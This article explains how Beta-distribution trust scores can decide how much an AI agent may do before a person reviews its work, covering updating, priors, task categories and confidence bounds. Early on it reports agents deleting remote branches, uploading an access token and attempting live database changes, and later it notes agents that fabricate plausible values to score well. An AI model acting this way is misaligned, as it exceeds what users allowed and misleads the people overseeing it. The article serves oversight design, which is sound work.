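# Beta-distribution trust scores for AI agents: counting successes and failures, and letting old evidence fade

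## What a Beta trust score is and what it is used for

A Beta trust score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an AI agent is to succeed at its next task of a certain kind. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as sending emails, running commands and filing expense reports. The score is calculated from running counts of the agent's past successes and failures. It is named after the Beta distribution, the probability distribution used to turn these counts into an estimate. Developers use the score to decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work.

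They want a rule like this because both simple policies fail. One is to check nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log: agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes each incident to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help and went further than the user intended.

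The other policy, checking everything, fails more slowly. People who face a steady stream of approval requests stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence, but Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for one requesting a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the testers had none of their own code at stake and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

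Other evidence points in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies people who review code changes written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%. The agents might have earned the extra approvals, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggests that habit is the better explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they gave up reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

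Anthropic uses a classifier, a second model that judges each action as it comes. A trust score is based instead on the agent's record. An agent may do a kind of task alone only if it has a long run of good results at that kind of task. Whether this is wise depends on whether the agent's past record is still a good guide to the next task, and the mathematics lets us state fairly precisely when it is.

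### From results to a distribution

Suppose an agent sorts support tickets. Its success rate, p, is the share of tickets it would sort correctly in the long run. An operator sees only a series of successes and failures, not p itself. The simplest model treats each result as a Bernoulli trial, which has two possible outcomes and the same probability of success, p, every time, regardless of the other results.

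Since p is unknown, the operator needs a way to write down which values of p are plausible. A Beta distribution does this with two parameters, α and β. It gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

with a constant in front that makes the total probability 1. When α and β both equal 1, the expression is the same for every p, so Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely. A larger α shifts the weight toward high success rates and a larger β toward low ones. If both grow, the curve narrows.

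The distribution that describes belief before a batch of results is the prior, and the one that describes belief afterwards is the posterior. Bayes's theorem gets from one to the other: multiply the prior density at each p by the probability that this p would have produced the results, then rescale. Say the agent completes some tasks, with s successes and f failures. If its success rate were p, that particular run of results would have probability p^s × (1−p)^f. (The binomial formula also multiplies by the number of orders in which the s successes could fall. That number does not depend on p, so it drops out in the rescaling.) The product is

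p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) × p^s × (1−p)^f = p^(α+s−1) × (1−p)^(β+f−1)

and the right-hand side is again a Beta density, with parameters α+s and β+f. So learning is addition. A success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 1 to β, and a program that stores these two numbers has no need to keep the history behind them.

The trust score is the mean of the distribution, α/(α+β). It is also the probability that the next task succeeds, because that probability is the average of the possible values of p, each weighted by how plausible it is.

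*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gives an example in which a process has produced seven good results and one bad one. The score starts at Beta(1, 1), so the success count is 1 + 7 = 8 and the failure count is 1 + 1 = 2. This gives Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 8/10 = 0.8. One more success would make it Beta(9, 2) and raise the mean to 0.82, while one more failure would make it Beta(8, 3) and lower the mean to 0.73.

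Jøsang and Ismail describe 0.8 as the "most likely value", which is slightly imprecise because 0.8 is the mean. The curve peaks at 7/8, or 0.875, which is the share of good results. The mean is lower because the two starting counts pull it toward one half, though this effect shrinks as results come in.

The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Under Beta(8, 2), there is a 98% probability that the agent's true success rate is above 0.5, but only a 23% probability that it is above 0.9. Eight results are enough to conclude that this agent very likely succeeds more often than it fails, but far too few to call it reliable.

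### What the counts take for granted

Counting successes and failures discards their order. An agent that succeeds seven times and then fails ends at Beta(8, 2), and so does one that fails once and then succeeds seven times. An operator might view the two agents quite differently, since the first has just failed for the first time, while the second has succeeded every time since its initial failure.

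Treating them alike is correct only if the order of the results carries no information. Probability theorists call this condition exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the sequence has the same probability. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) gives an example that starts from Beta(1, 1), with the results success, failure, success, success. The first success has probability 1/2, the failure then has probability 1/3, and the next two successes have probabilities 2/4 and 3/5. The product is 1/20. If the failure comes last instead, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5, and the product is still 1/20.

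Exchangeability also justifies talking about an agent's "true success rate" p, even though nobody can find p by inspecting the agent. Suppose an operator would regard the results as exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter, however long the sequence ran. In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such an operator must expect the share of successes to settle at some limit. The operator's probabilities for future results must also match those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown rate, holds a prior over its value, and treats each result as a Bernoulli trial at that rate. The operator can therefore talk about a fixed unknown rate without any further belief about the agent's inner nature.

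The theorem does not specify the prior, so using a Beta distribution is a choice, and its main advantage is easy arithmetic. The choice matters less as the record grows because, as Zabell explains, after enough results the operator's belief will be close to the observed frequency under nearly any prior.

The judgement that order doesn't matter can be wrong. It is reasonable when an agent runs the same model with the same tools on the same mix of tasks, but much less so once the provider has replaced the model, harder tickets have started to arrive, or the agent has begun to learn from corrections (in which case its later results should be better than its earlier ones). Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings to lure buyers, by praising each other and making honest sales first. The sellers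 knew that those honest sales were not exchangeable with the sale of the painting.

Many trust scores respond to such worries by letting old evidence fade, so that a recent failure weighs more than an old one. This gives up exchangeability. Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, writes the plain count's assumption as an equation in which the success rate at each step equals the rate at the step before. A designer who fades evidence accepts that this equation may be false. The two counts still produce a Beta distribution, but de Finetti's argument no longer justifies it, because the designer no longer assumes one fixed rate for the distribution to describe, and so has to justify the fading on other grounds.

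### From the sunrise to software agents

About 250 years ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the probability that the next trial succeeds after r successes in m trials, assuming every success rate was equally likely at the outset. His answer, the rule of succession, is (r+1)/(m+2). This is also the mean of a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1) and is updated with the same trials, which is the most common trust score in use today.

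Laplace illustrated this rule with the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. As Zabell points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what governs days and seasons, though critics who mock the figure usually leave this out. The rule counts only repeated outcomes, and an agent's trust score has the same limit. An operator who knows why the agent failed last week, or that its provider changed the model overnight, has evidence that the counts of successes and failures don't include.

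The assumptions behind the rule also give the probability of an unbroken run of successes. If an agent has succeeded at all of its first n tasks, the probability that it will succeed at all of its first N tasks is (n+1)/(N+1). An agent with 99 successes and no failures therefore has a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99, of succeeding at its next task, but a probability of only 100/200, or one half, of succeeding at all of its next hundred tasks. An agent left to work alone usually works through a long run of tasks, so the second probability matters at least as much as the first.

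Philosophers and statisticians argued over the starting assumption for the next century and a half. The English philosopher W. E. Johnson replaced Laplace's formula with a family of formulas. For two possible outcomes, the formula is (r+k)/(m+2k), where k can be any positive number. In a trust score, k is the starting count for both successes and failures. Johnson had also stated the condition of exchangeability, which he called the "permutation postulate", in 1924, some years before de Finetti's theorem.

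People began applying these ideas about induction to trust when commerce moved online. Sites such as eBay let buyers rate sellers and added up the ratings, but most schemes for turning ratings into a reputation had no particular theory behind them. In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail proposed treating the ratings as evidence for a Beta distribution. A buyer could report both satisfaction and dissatisfaction by degree, so a mixed experience might add half a point to each count. Ratings from several buyers were added together. For display, Jøsang and Ismail rescaled the mean to run from −1 to 1, so seven good results and one bad one give 0.6. Their system already had a forgetting factor, since sellers may change their behaviour, and they noted that forgetting makes the order of the ratings matter. They also insisted that a reputation always reflects the views of whoever gave the feedback, and that no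 objective reputation exists.

Designers of AI agents now use most of these methods for several purposes. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta score to decide when an agent may see more sensitive information. An operation that breaks no policy counts as a success, the counts start at Beta(1, 1), and the system normally considers the last 100 operations. The paper's example threshold is 0.98. If every operation had a weight of 1, an agent could pass with at most one violation in those 100 operations.

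*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) gives Beta scores to agents that vote on what enters a shared knowledge base, so that agents with better records have more say. In simulations with 100 artificial agents, weighting votes by reputation raised the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under heavy adversity. The weights also included a second measure, which spreads trust through the network of agents, so these gains cannot be attributed to the Beta score alone.

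In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate with each other over repeated rounds. The model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score, which starts at 0.5. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) think one score per agent is not enough. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, they keep five, for qualities such as factual reliability and conduct, because an agent can behave agreeably while getting its facts badly wrong. They too tested their design on simulated agents.

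### A running example

*Earned Autonomy* (2026), by Ken Schachter, is one of the fullest descriptions of such a score in everyday office work. Schachter is a game developer, and he describes the AI "virtual producer" he is building for small game studios. He gives no error rates and no comparison with other methods, so the article is better evidence of how a designer reasons than of how well the design works. He objects to reviewing everything an agent does because it is tiring and because the agent then saves the user little effort. If an agent may only write drafts, the worst it can produce is a bad draft, but the user still has to manage every task.

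Schachter keeps a separate pair of counts for every combination of agent and task category. Each pair starts at Beta(1, 1), and the score determines how freely the agent may act in that category. He gives these counts for one agent:

| Category | Success count (α) | Failure count (β) | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage | 85 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Expense reports | 48 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Publisher emails | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
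| Project scoping | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

He keeps the rows apart because a combined score would be misleading. The rows add up to 144 and 16, which would give the agent a single score of 0.90. That is about right for its ticket sorting but much too high for its emails to publishers.

The counts differ from the number of tasks because each starts at 1, a rejected action adds more to β than an approved one adds to α, and the counts shrink when a category goes unused. Schachter describes the first row as 85 tasks with 8 corrections, which is imprecise under his own rules. The counts come mostly from a user's approvals and dismissals, so a user who starts approving actions without reading them will push the score up.

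## Define the task category and what counts as success

Schachter's table has four rows because he chose to divide the work that way. Suppose the agent's next task is to email a price quote to a publisher the studio has never dealt with. The agent may have succeeded at 95% of all its emails, two thirds of those to publishers, and one of the two that quoted a price. All of these figures are accurate, but they give very different estimates of this email's chance of success, depending on the category.

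Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one, and every new case belongs to many such groups. The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. If so, an operator can't avoid it by switching from percentages to a Beta distribution. Using the narrowest class doesn't help either, because that class contains only the new task, which has no results yet.

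### How wide a category should be

The widest category is everything the agent does, but a single score for all of it can hide poor performance on risky tasks. If an agent has succeeded at 95 of 100 routine tasks and 2 of 5 risky ones, its overall success rate is 97 of 105, or 92%, which seems high enough to justify giving it some freedom. Counting the two kinds of task separately, each starting at Beta(1, 1), gives a trust score of 0.94 for routine tasks and 0.43 for risky ones.

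The 92% is a fair forecast only if future work has the same mix, with about one risky task in 21. If half of next month's tasks are risky, the same success rates imply an overall rate of 67.5%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights each category's success rate by the share of future work that the operator expects in it. This gives a sensible overall figure, but that figure is little help in deciding whether to let the agent do a particular risky task.

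Online markets ran into this problem early. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical seller with 198 good sales of a $1 SIM card and two bad sales of a $700 phone. This seller's single score is 0.99, which doesn't help someone buying a phone. The sellers of the fake painting on eBay exploited the same weakness, which *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) calls value imbalance. *ReputationPro* replaces the single score with three: one for the exact product, one for the wider product category within a price range, and one for the price range alone.

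The price ranges matter for AI agents too, because tasks on the same subject can carry very different risks. Schachter reports that early prototypes gave each agent a single score, and that agents that had earned trust on routine tasks went on to carry out new and risky ones in the same domain. A category should therefore reflect how much harm a mistake would do as well as what the task is about.

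Every split leaves fewer results in each category. If an operator divides 105 results evenly among 21 categories, each gets five. An agent that succeeds at all five has a trust score of 0.86, but the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 0.61. After 100 successes in 100 tasks, that bound is 0.97.

Even in a fairly narrow category, an average success rate can hide tasks that an agent does poorly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a language model before and after further training, on five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.62, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are probably due to chance, since the model attempted each task a limited number of times.

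It is reasonable to split a category when there is some reason to expect different success rates within it, or when a failure in one part would do far more harm than in another. Operators should set the boundaries before they look at the results, because otherwise they could move each failure into its own small category and leave the original category with no failures.

### Letting categories borrow evidence

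A hierarchical model is a compromise between keeping one pair of counts for everything and keeping a separate pair for each category. It gives each category its own success rate but treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the categories. The fewer results a category has, the more its score depends on results from the other categories.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a Beta distribution with parameters μν and (1−μ)ν to describe how success rates vary across task categories. μ is the average success rate, and ν measures how similar the categories are. The two parameters serve as each category's starting counts of successes and failures, so a new category starts with a lot of borrowed evidence when ν is large. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) writes the same distribution with a dispersion δ, equal to 1/(ν+1). The variance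 between the categories' success rates is then μ(1−μ)δ, which gives a simple way to estimate ν.

Suppose an agent has written 400 emails in each of four categories, with success rates of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The average is 0.90 and the variance between the categories is 0.005. Dividing 0.005 by 0.90 × 0.10 gives δ ≈ 0.056, so ν = 17. A fifth category, emails to publishers, therefore starts with a success count of 0.90 × 17 = 15.3 and a failure count of 1.7. If the agent then gets two of its first four publisher emails right, its score is 17.3/21, or 0.82. If the category had started from Beta(1, 1), the score would be 0.50.

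The amount of borrowing depends on how much the other categories' success rates differ. If those rates had been 0.70, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, the average would still be 0.90, but ν would be only about 4 and the new category's score would be 0.70. Scores for categories with long records hardly change. In the first example, the score for the category with 320 successes in 400 emails rises from 0.800 to 0.804.

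This shortcut treats μ and ν as known, although four categories provide very little data for estimating them. A full hierarchical model also gives each a probability distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also let the analyst enter ranges for the assumptions behind those distributions, so the result is a range of possible answers.

Borrowing information from other categories can make a comparison more accurate when one category has little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models on three sets of questions, one of them small. A standard interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero, so an analyst relying on it would have missed a real difference. A hierarchical model, which borrows information across the sets, reduced the noise from the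 small one.

The method misleads when the operator could have foreseen that the new category would differ from the others. In the email example, the calculation assumes there was no reason to expect publisher emails to be harder than the rest. That assumption doesn't hold for the five risky tasks. If their category started with the equivalent of 20 borrowed results at the routine success rate of 95%, the agent's score would be 0.95 before it had tried any risky task, and 0.84 after two successes in five.

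More data on routine work doesn't fix this. Most agents have long records on many low-stakes tasks and almost none on high-stakes ones, so the estimate of ν mainly reflects how similar the low-stakes categories are, and it can be large even if high-stakes work is quite different. In *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, Teacy (2006) built a model that uses similar agents to assess an unfamiliar one, but only to the extent that their behaviour has turned out to be correlated. He did not extend it to different tasks, because ability at one kind of action need not imply ability at another.

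Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow borrowing evidence between programming in Python and programming in C++, but not between programming and law, which they think draw on largely separate skills. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that success under guided assistance is limited evidence of an ability to work alone. A cautious operator would share evidence between categories only when the skills, the stakes and the amount of human help are similar.

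### Choosing what to record as a success

Unlike most software, language models have no specification to judge failures against, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability relative to a stated definition of failure and a stated way of scoring. A trust score likewise estimates the probability of whatever event the operator counts as a success.

Approval is the easiest event to record. It measures whether a reviewer was willing to let a draft through at that moment. It is available immediately and can reflect qualities such as tone that are hard to test automatically. But it depends on how carefully the reviewer read the draft, so approval fatigue makes it less informative.

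Checking correctness later comes closer to what operators care about, such as whether the ticket reached the right team or the expense matched the receipt. Such checks take time and work and can still miss problems. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent that makes up a plausible value can get the same score as one that computed it. The paper re-examined results on 108 professional tasks and 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Far fewer results held up when they also had to be repeatable, honestly reported and reached through real computation.

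Absence of complaint is the weakest measure, because it mixes satisfied people with those who didn't notice the mistake or didn't bother to report it. Chicago Booth's *making bid for more accurate ebay seller profiles* explains that unhappy buyers often stay silent because complaining takes effort, and at least one seller has sued over negative feedback. eBay divided a seller's positive ratings by the number of rated transactions, while the economists Nosko and Tadelis divide them by all transactions. If 100 buyers leave 60 positive ratings, one negative rating and 39 blanks, eBay's method gives 98% and theirs gives 60%. Some of the silent buyers were surely satisfied, so 60% isn't the true share of satisfied buyers either. The problem gets worse when an agent acts without review, because silence is then often the only result.

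These measures can disagree about a single email. For example, a reviewer may approve an email, the price in it may later prove wrong, and the publisher may never complain. An operator who counts approvals one week and the results of later checks the next will get a score that is hard to interpret. To decide whether an agent may work alone, it is most useful to ask whether its work would have been acceptable as the agent left it.

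### Giving partial credit

Approval alone doesn't show that an agent succeeded if reviewers fix its drafts before approving them. Schachter noticed that some agents had earned the right to act alone in categories where users kept rewriting their drafts, because the system recorded each approval as a full success. He now compares each draft with the approved version using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. He converts this distance to a percentage.

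| Share of the text changed | Update to the counts |
|---|---|
| 0% | α + 1.0 |
| 1–15% | α + 0.7 |
| 16–40% | α + 0.3 |
| 41–70% | no change |
| 71% or more | β + 0.5 |

A draft that the user dismisses adds 2 to β. A rewrite adds less because the user still chose to send some version of the agent's work. Schachter calls this the most valuable feature he built and reports that scores matched quality only after he added it, though he gives no figures.

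Edit distance measures the length of a correction, which can have little to do with its importance. If a user changes a price from $10,000 to $1,000, the edit deletes only one character, so the agent gets most or all of the credit for an email with a tenfold error. The agent may get no credit for an accurate email that the user rephrases to suit personal taste.

The scale also overrates agents whose drafts regularly need editing. A moderately edited draft adds 0.3 to α and nothing to β, so the other 0.7 is not counted as failure. If users moderately edit all of an agent's first 40 drafts, α is 13 and β is 1, and the score is 0.93, well above the 0.85 that Schachter requires before an agent may act alone. Partial credit slows the rise, but the score still approaches 1 unless users also rewrite or dismiss some drafts.

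Splitting a whole point between the two counts, as Jøsang and Ismail do with mixed ratings, avoids this. Each moderately edited draft then adds 0.3 to α and 0.7 to β, so 40 of them give counts of 13 and 29 and a score of 0.31. But the score now estimates the average credit per draft instead of the probability of success. Ten drafts worth half a point each produce the same counts as five perfect drafts and five useless ones.

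Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, solve this by keeping a separate count for each possible grade. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and learning is still addition, since each result adds 1 to the count for its grade. If there are k possible grades and grade i has occurred r times in n results, the probability that the next result has grade i is

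(r + 2/k) / (n + 2)

With two grades, this is Laplace's rule again. With five grades, ten ratings in the middle give the middle grade a probability of 0.87. Five ratings at the bottom and five at the top give each of those grades a probability of 0.45. The two cases have the same average rating, but separate counts for each grade distinguish them.

The starting counts add up to 2 however many grades there are. Jøsang and Haller reject starting each grade at 1 because, with 100 possible grades, a grade that had occurred in all 100 observations would still have a probability of only about one half.

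Schachter's five bands plus outright dismissal would make six grades. Suppose an agent has produced 40 drafts, of which 20 needed no edits, 10 needed minor edits and 10 received lower grades. The probability that the next draft needs no edits is 0.48, and that it needs at most minor edits is 0.73. The combined probability of any set of grades still follows a Beta distribution. An operator can therefore store all six counts, decide later which grades are good enough, and combine the counts into one success count and one failure count.

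### Counting results that are not independent

Suppose an agent processes 50 copies of the same vendor's invoice and gets them all right. Starting from Beta(1, 1) and counting each copy as a separate success gives a score of 0.98. But after the first few copies, the rest provide very little evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar invoice.

Milletarì and Kundu show the size of this effect by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates drawn from between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.48. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.025, but accounting for the grouping by task raises it to 0.073. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, the 400 attempts gave about as much information as 47 attempts at different tasks.

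Their formula for the variance explains the difference. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is the variance in success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Extra attempts at the same tasks shrink only the second term. Rearranging the formula gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

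MN / (1 + (N−1)δ)

Here δ is τ²/(μ(1−μ)), the same measure of dispersion as before, applied to tasks within one category. For the 50 invoices, M is 1 and N is 50. If δ is 0.5, they count as about two results, and the score is 0.75 instead of 0.98. Even a thousand copies would count as no more than two results.

An operator who can't estimate δ can set it to 1, the most cautious value, and record each group of near-identical tasks as one result. If the agent gets 48 of the 50 copies right, the group adds 0.96 to α and 0.04 to β.

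How much to discount the copies depends on what the score has to predict. If the next task is another copy of the same invoice, all 50 results are directly relevant. Schachter labels an action a known pattern after at least three consistent approvals and treats it as less risky until 60 days pass without the action recurring. Each known pattern is in effect a very narrow category. If the same approvals also count in full toward expense reports in general, a few regular vendors could account for most of the 48 in his table.

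Failures can also come in groups. One wrong exchange rate may spoil 50 expense reports, and recording 50 failures would count one mistake 50 times. Agents that remember earlier tasks are harder to handle, because an early error can affect everything that follows. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

The same result can also enter the record twice. Teacy warns that when several sources report overlapping observations, the shared ones get too much weight. A trust score has this problem if a reviewer's approval and an automatic check each add 1 to α for the same email.

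## Set the starting counts and measure certainty

A new category has no results, so the operator has to choose α and β before the agent begins. As when categories borrow evidence, the operator can set them from an expected success rate, here called the base rate a, and a weight W. The weight is the number of results the expectation counts as. The starting counts are then aW successes and (1−a)W failures. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang normally sets W to 2, which gives Beta(1, 1) when the base rate is one half.

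After n results, the trust score is a weighted average of the base rate, with weight W/(W+n), and the observed success rate, with weight n/(W+n). The results therefore outweigh the starting counts once n exceeds W, and they have 90% of the weight when n reaches 9W.

### Four ways to start

The table compares four choices. Its last column shows how many successes in a row an agent needs before its lower bound reaches 0.99. The agent's true success rate has a 95% probability of exceeding this bound.

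| Starting counts | Starting score | Score after 10 successes | Results that supply 90% of the score | Successes for a lower bound of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 9 | 191 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 18 | 298 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 90 | 904 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 180 | 454 |

Statisticians call Beta(½, ½) the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. Like Beta(1, 1), it gives success and failure equal weight, but its density is highest near 0 and 1, so it treats very low and very high success rates as more likely than middling ones. A few successes make low rates unlikely and leave most of the probability close to 1, so this prior is the least cautious of the four after a run with no failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among those meant to express no information.

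Beta(5, 5) is a cautious choice. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses it to average agents' votes on notes shared by coding agents. Three upvotes and no downvotes raise the average from 0.50 to 0.62, compared with 0.80 under Beta(1, 1). A good agent also has to wait longer for a good score with Beta(5, 5).

An operator might choose Beta(18, 2) after running 200 test tasks, seeing the agent succeed at 90% of them, and judging the whole set to be worth 20 real results. The agent starts with a high score, but it needs to complete more tasks without a failure than it would under Beta(1, 1) to support a claim of 0.99, because its starting counts include two failures.

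When an agent has no recorded failures, the starting failure count matters far more than its size suggests. Jøsang proposes giving newcomers to an online community the community's average rating as their base rate. If other agents succeed 90% of the time and W is 2, a new agent starts at Beta(1.8, 0.2). These starting counts add up to only two results, but with them the agent needs only about 100 successes to reach a lower bound of 0.99.

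Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show the same sensitivity with a medical example. A new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. A uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, but the bound falls towards zero as the analyst shrinks both starting counts together. They find all these symmetric priors implausible because each gives a 50% chance that the drug harms most patients. They start instead from the older drug's known risk of 0.15%, give it the weight of 28 patients, and get an upper bound of 0.11%.

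That is sensible when the older product has a long record in the same use, but harder to justify for an AI agent whose starting counts come from tests or from a similar agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that such a forecast can go wrong because the sample is small or the new product doesn't belong with the old ones. They knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

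More evidence from the old setting doesn't remove this doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much clean driving in one setting supports confidence in a self-driving vehicle in another. Confidence is 0.844 with 200 clean scenarios from the new setting alone. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. That ceiling depends partly on the analyst's initial confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, which is 90% in this case. So an operator has good reason to cap the weight of test results, however many tests the agent passes.

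### The certainty behind a score

In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) note that a single probability can't distinguish one good outcome in two from 100 in 200. Schachter makes the same point with Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10), which both have a mean of 0.90. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the first represents eight successes and no failures, and the second represents 89 successes and nine failures (he writes 88 and 8). The lower bound is about 0.72 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

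The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the Beta distribution, which any statistics package and most spreadsheets can calculate. If we take the counts in Schachter's table at face value, the lower bound is 0.91 for expense reports, 0.86 for support triage, 0.44 for publisher emails and 0.25 for project scoping. So although the agent scores 0.67 for publisher emails, it may fail at more than half of them.

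The mean is still the right number for predicting results. Under Beta(9, 1), the operator should expect about 10 failures in the next 100 tasks, not the 28 implied by the lower bound. The lower bound is for judging whether the record supports a claim that the agent meets a given level of reliability.

Confusing the two can make a cautious estimate dangerous. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate, they calculate a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using the mean, which also reflected what experts knew about the test, they get 5.3%. Overstating the false-alarm rate made the disorder look about a third as likely. An operator would make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate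 for an automatic checker and then dismissing its first warning about an agent.

### How much clean work a claim takes

For an unbroken run of successes, the lower bound has a simple formula. If the agent starts at Beta(1, 1) and succeeds at all of its first n tasks, the distribution is Beta(n+1, 1), with density (n+1)p^n. The probability that the success rate exceeds x is the area under this curve from x to 1:

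P(p > x) = 1 − x^(n+1)

For 95% confidence, x^(n+1) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(x) − 1. The table rounds this minimum up to whole tasks and shows how the total changes if you use the Jeffreys prior or the agent fails once.

| Claimed success rate | All successes, from Beta(1, 1) | All successes, from Beta(½, ½) | Total results with one failure, from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
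| above 0.95 | 58 | 38 | 92 |
| above 0.99 | 298 | 191 | 472 |
| above 0.999 | 2,994 | 1,920 | 4,741 |

Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the first column of totals is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the operator will tolerate. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. Cutting the tolerable failure rate to a tenth requires ten times as many successes without a failure. The results must also be independent, so 298 near-identical invoices are not enough. A score that lets old evidence fade may never hold enough results to support the stronger claims.

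The rule puts an upper limit on an agent's underlying failure rate. Tuyl and colleagues correct a common misreading, that an agent with n clean results will have at most three failures in its next n tasks. The number of failures also varies by chance. With a uniform prior and a large n, the probability of no failures in the next n tasks is about 1/2, of one failure 1/4, of two 1/8, and so on. The probability of three or fewer is about 15/16, just under 94%, so a 95% limit has to allow for four.

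### Rare and severe failures

Suppose an operator can tolerate an agent destroying a customer's data at most once in 100,000 tasks. By the Rule of Three, the operator needs about 300,000 tasks without such a loss to be 95% confident that the agent meets that limit. At 200 tasks a day, that takes more than four years, and few operators will run the same agent on the same work for that long.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Civil aviation required catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. After watching a program run without failure for some time, an observer with no prior beliefs gives it even odds of running that long again. To give it even odds of running another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is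 not excessive, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must already believe the chance is close to even before the test begins.

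Simulation can supply more results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set any fixed numerical limit and say that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If an automatic grader misses half of all severe failures, 300,000 tasks with none detected support only the claim that no more than one task in 50,000 fails severely.

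Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior beliefs without assuming more than the analyst knows. The analyst states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

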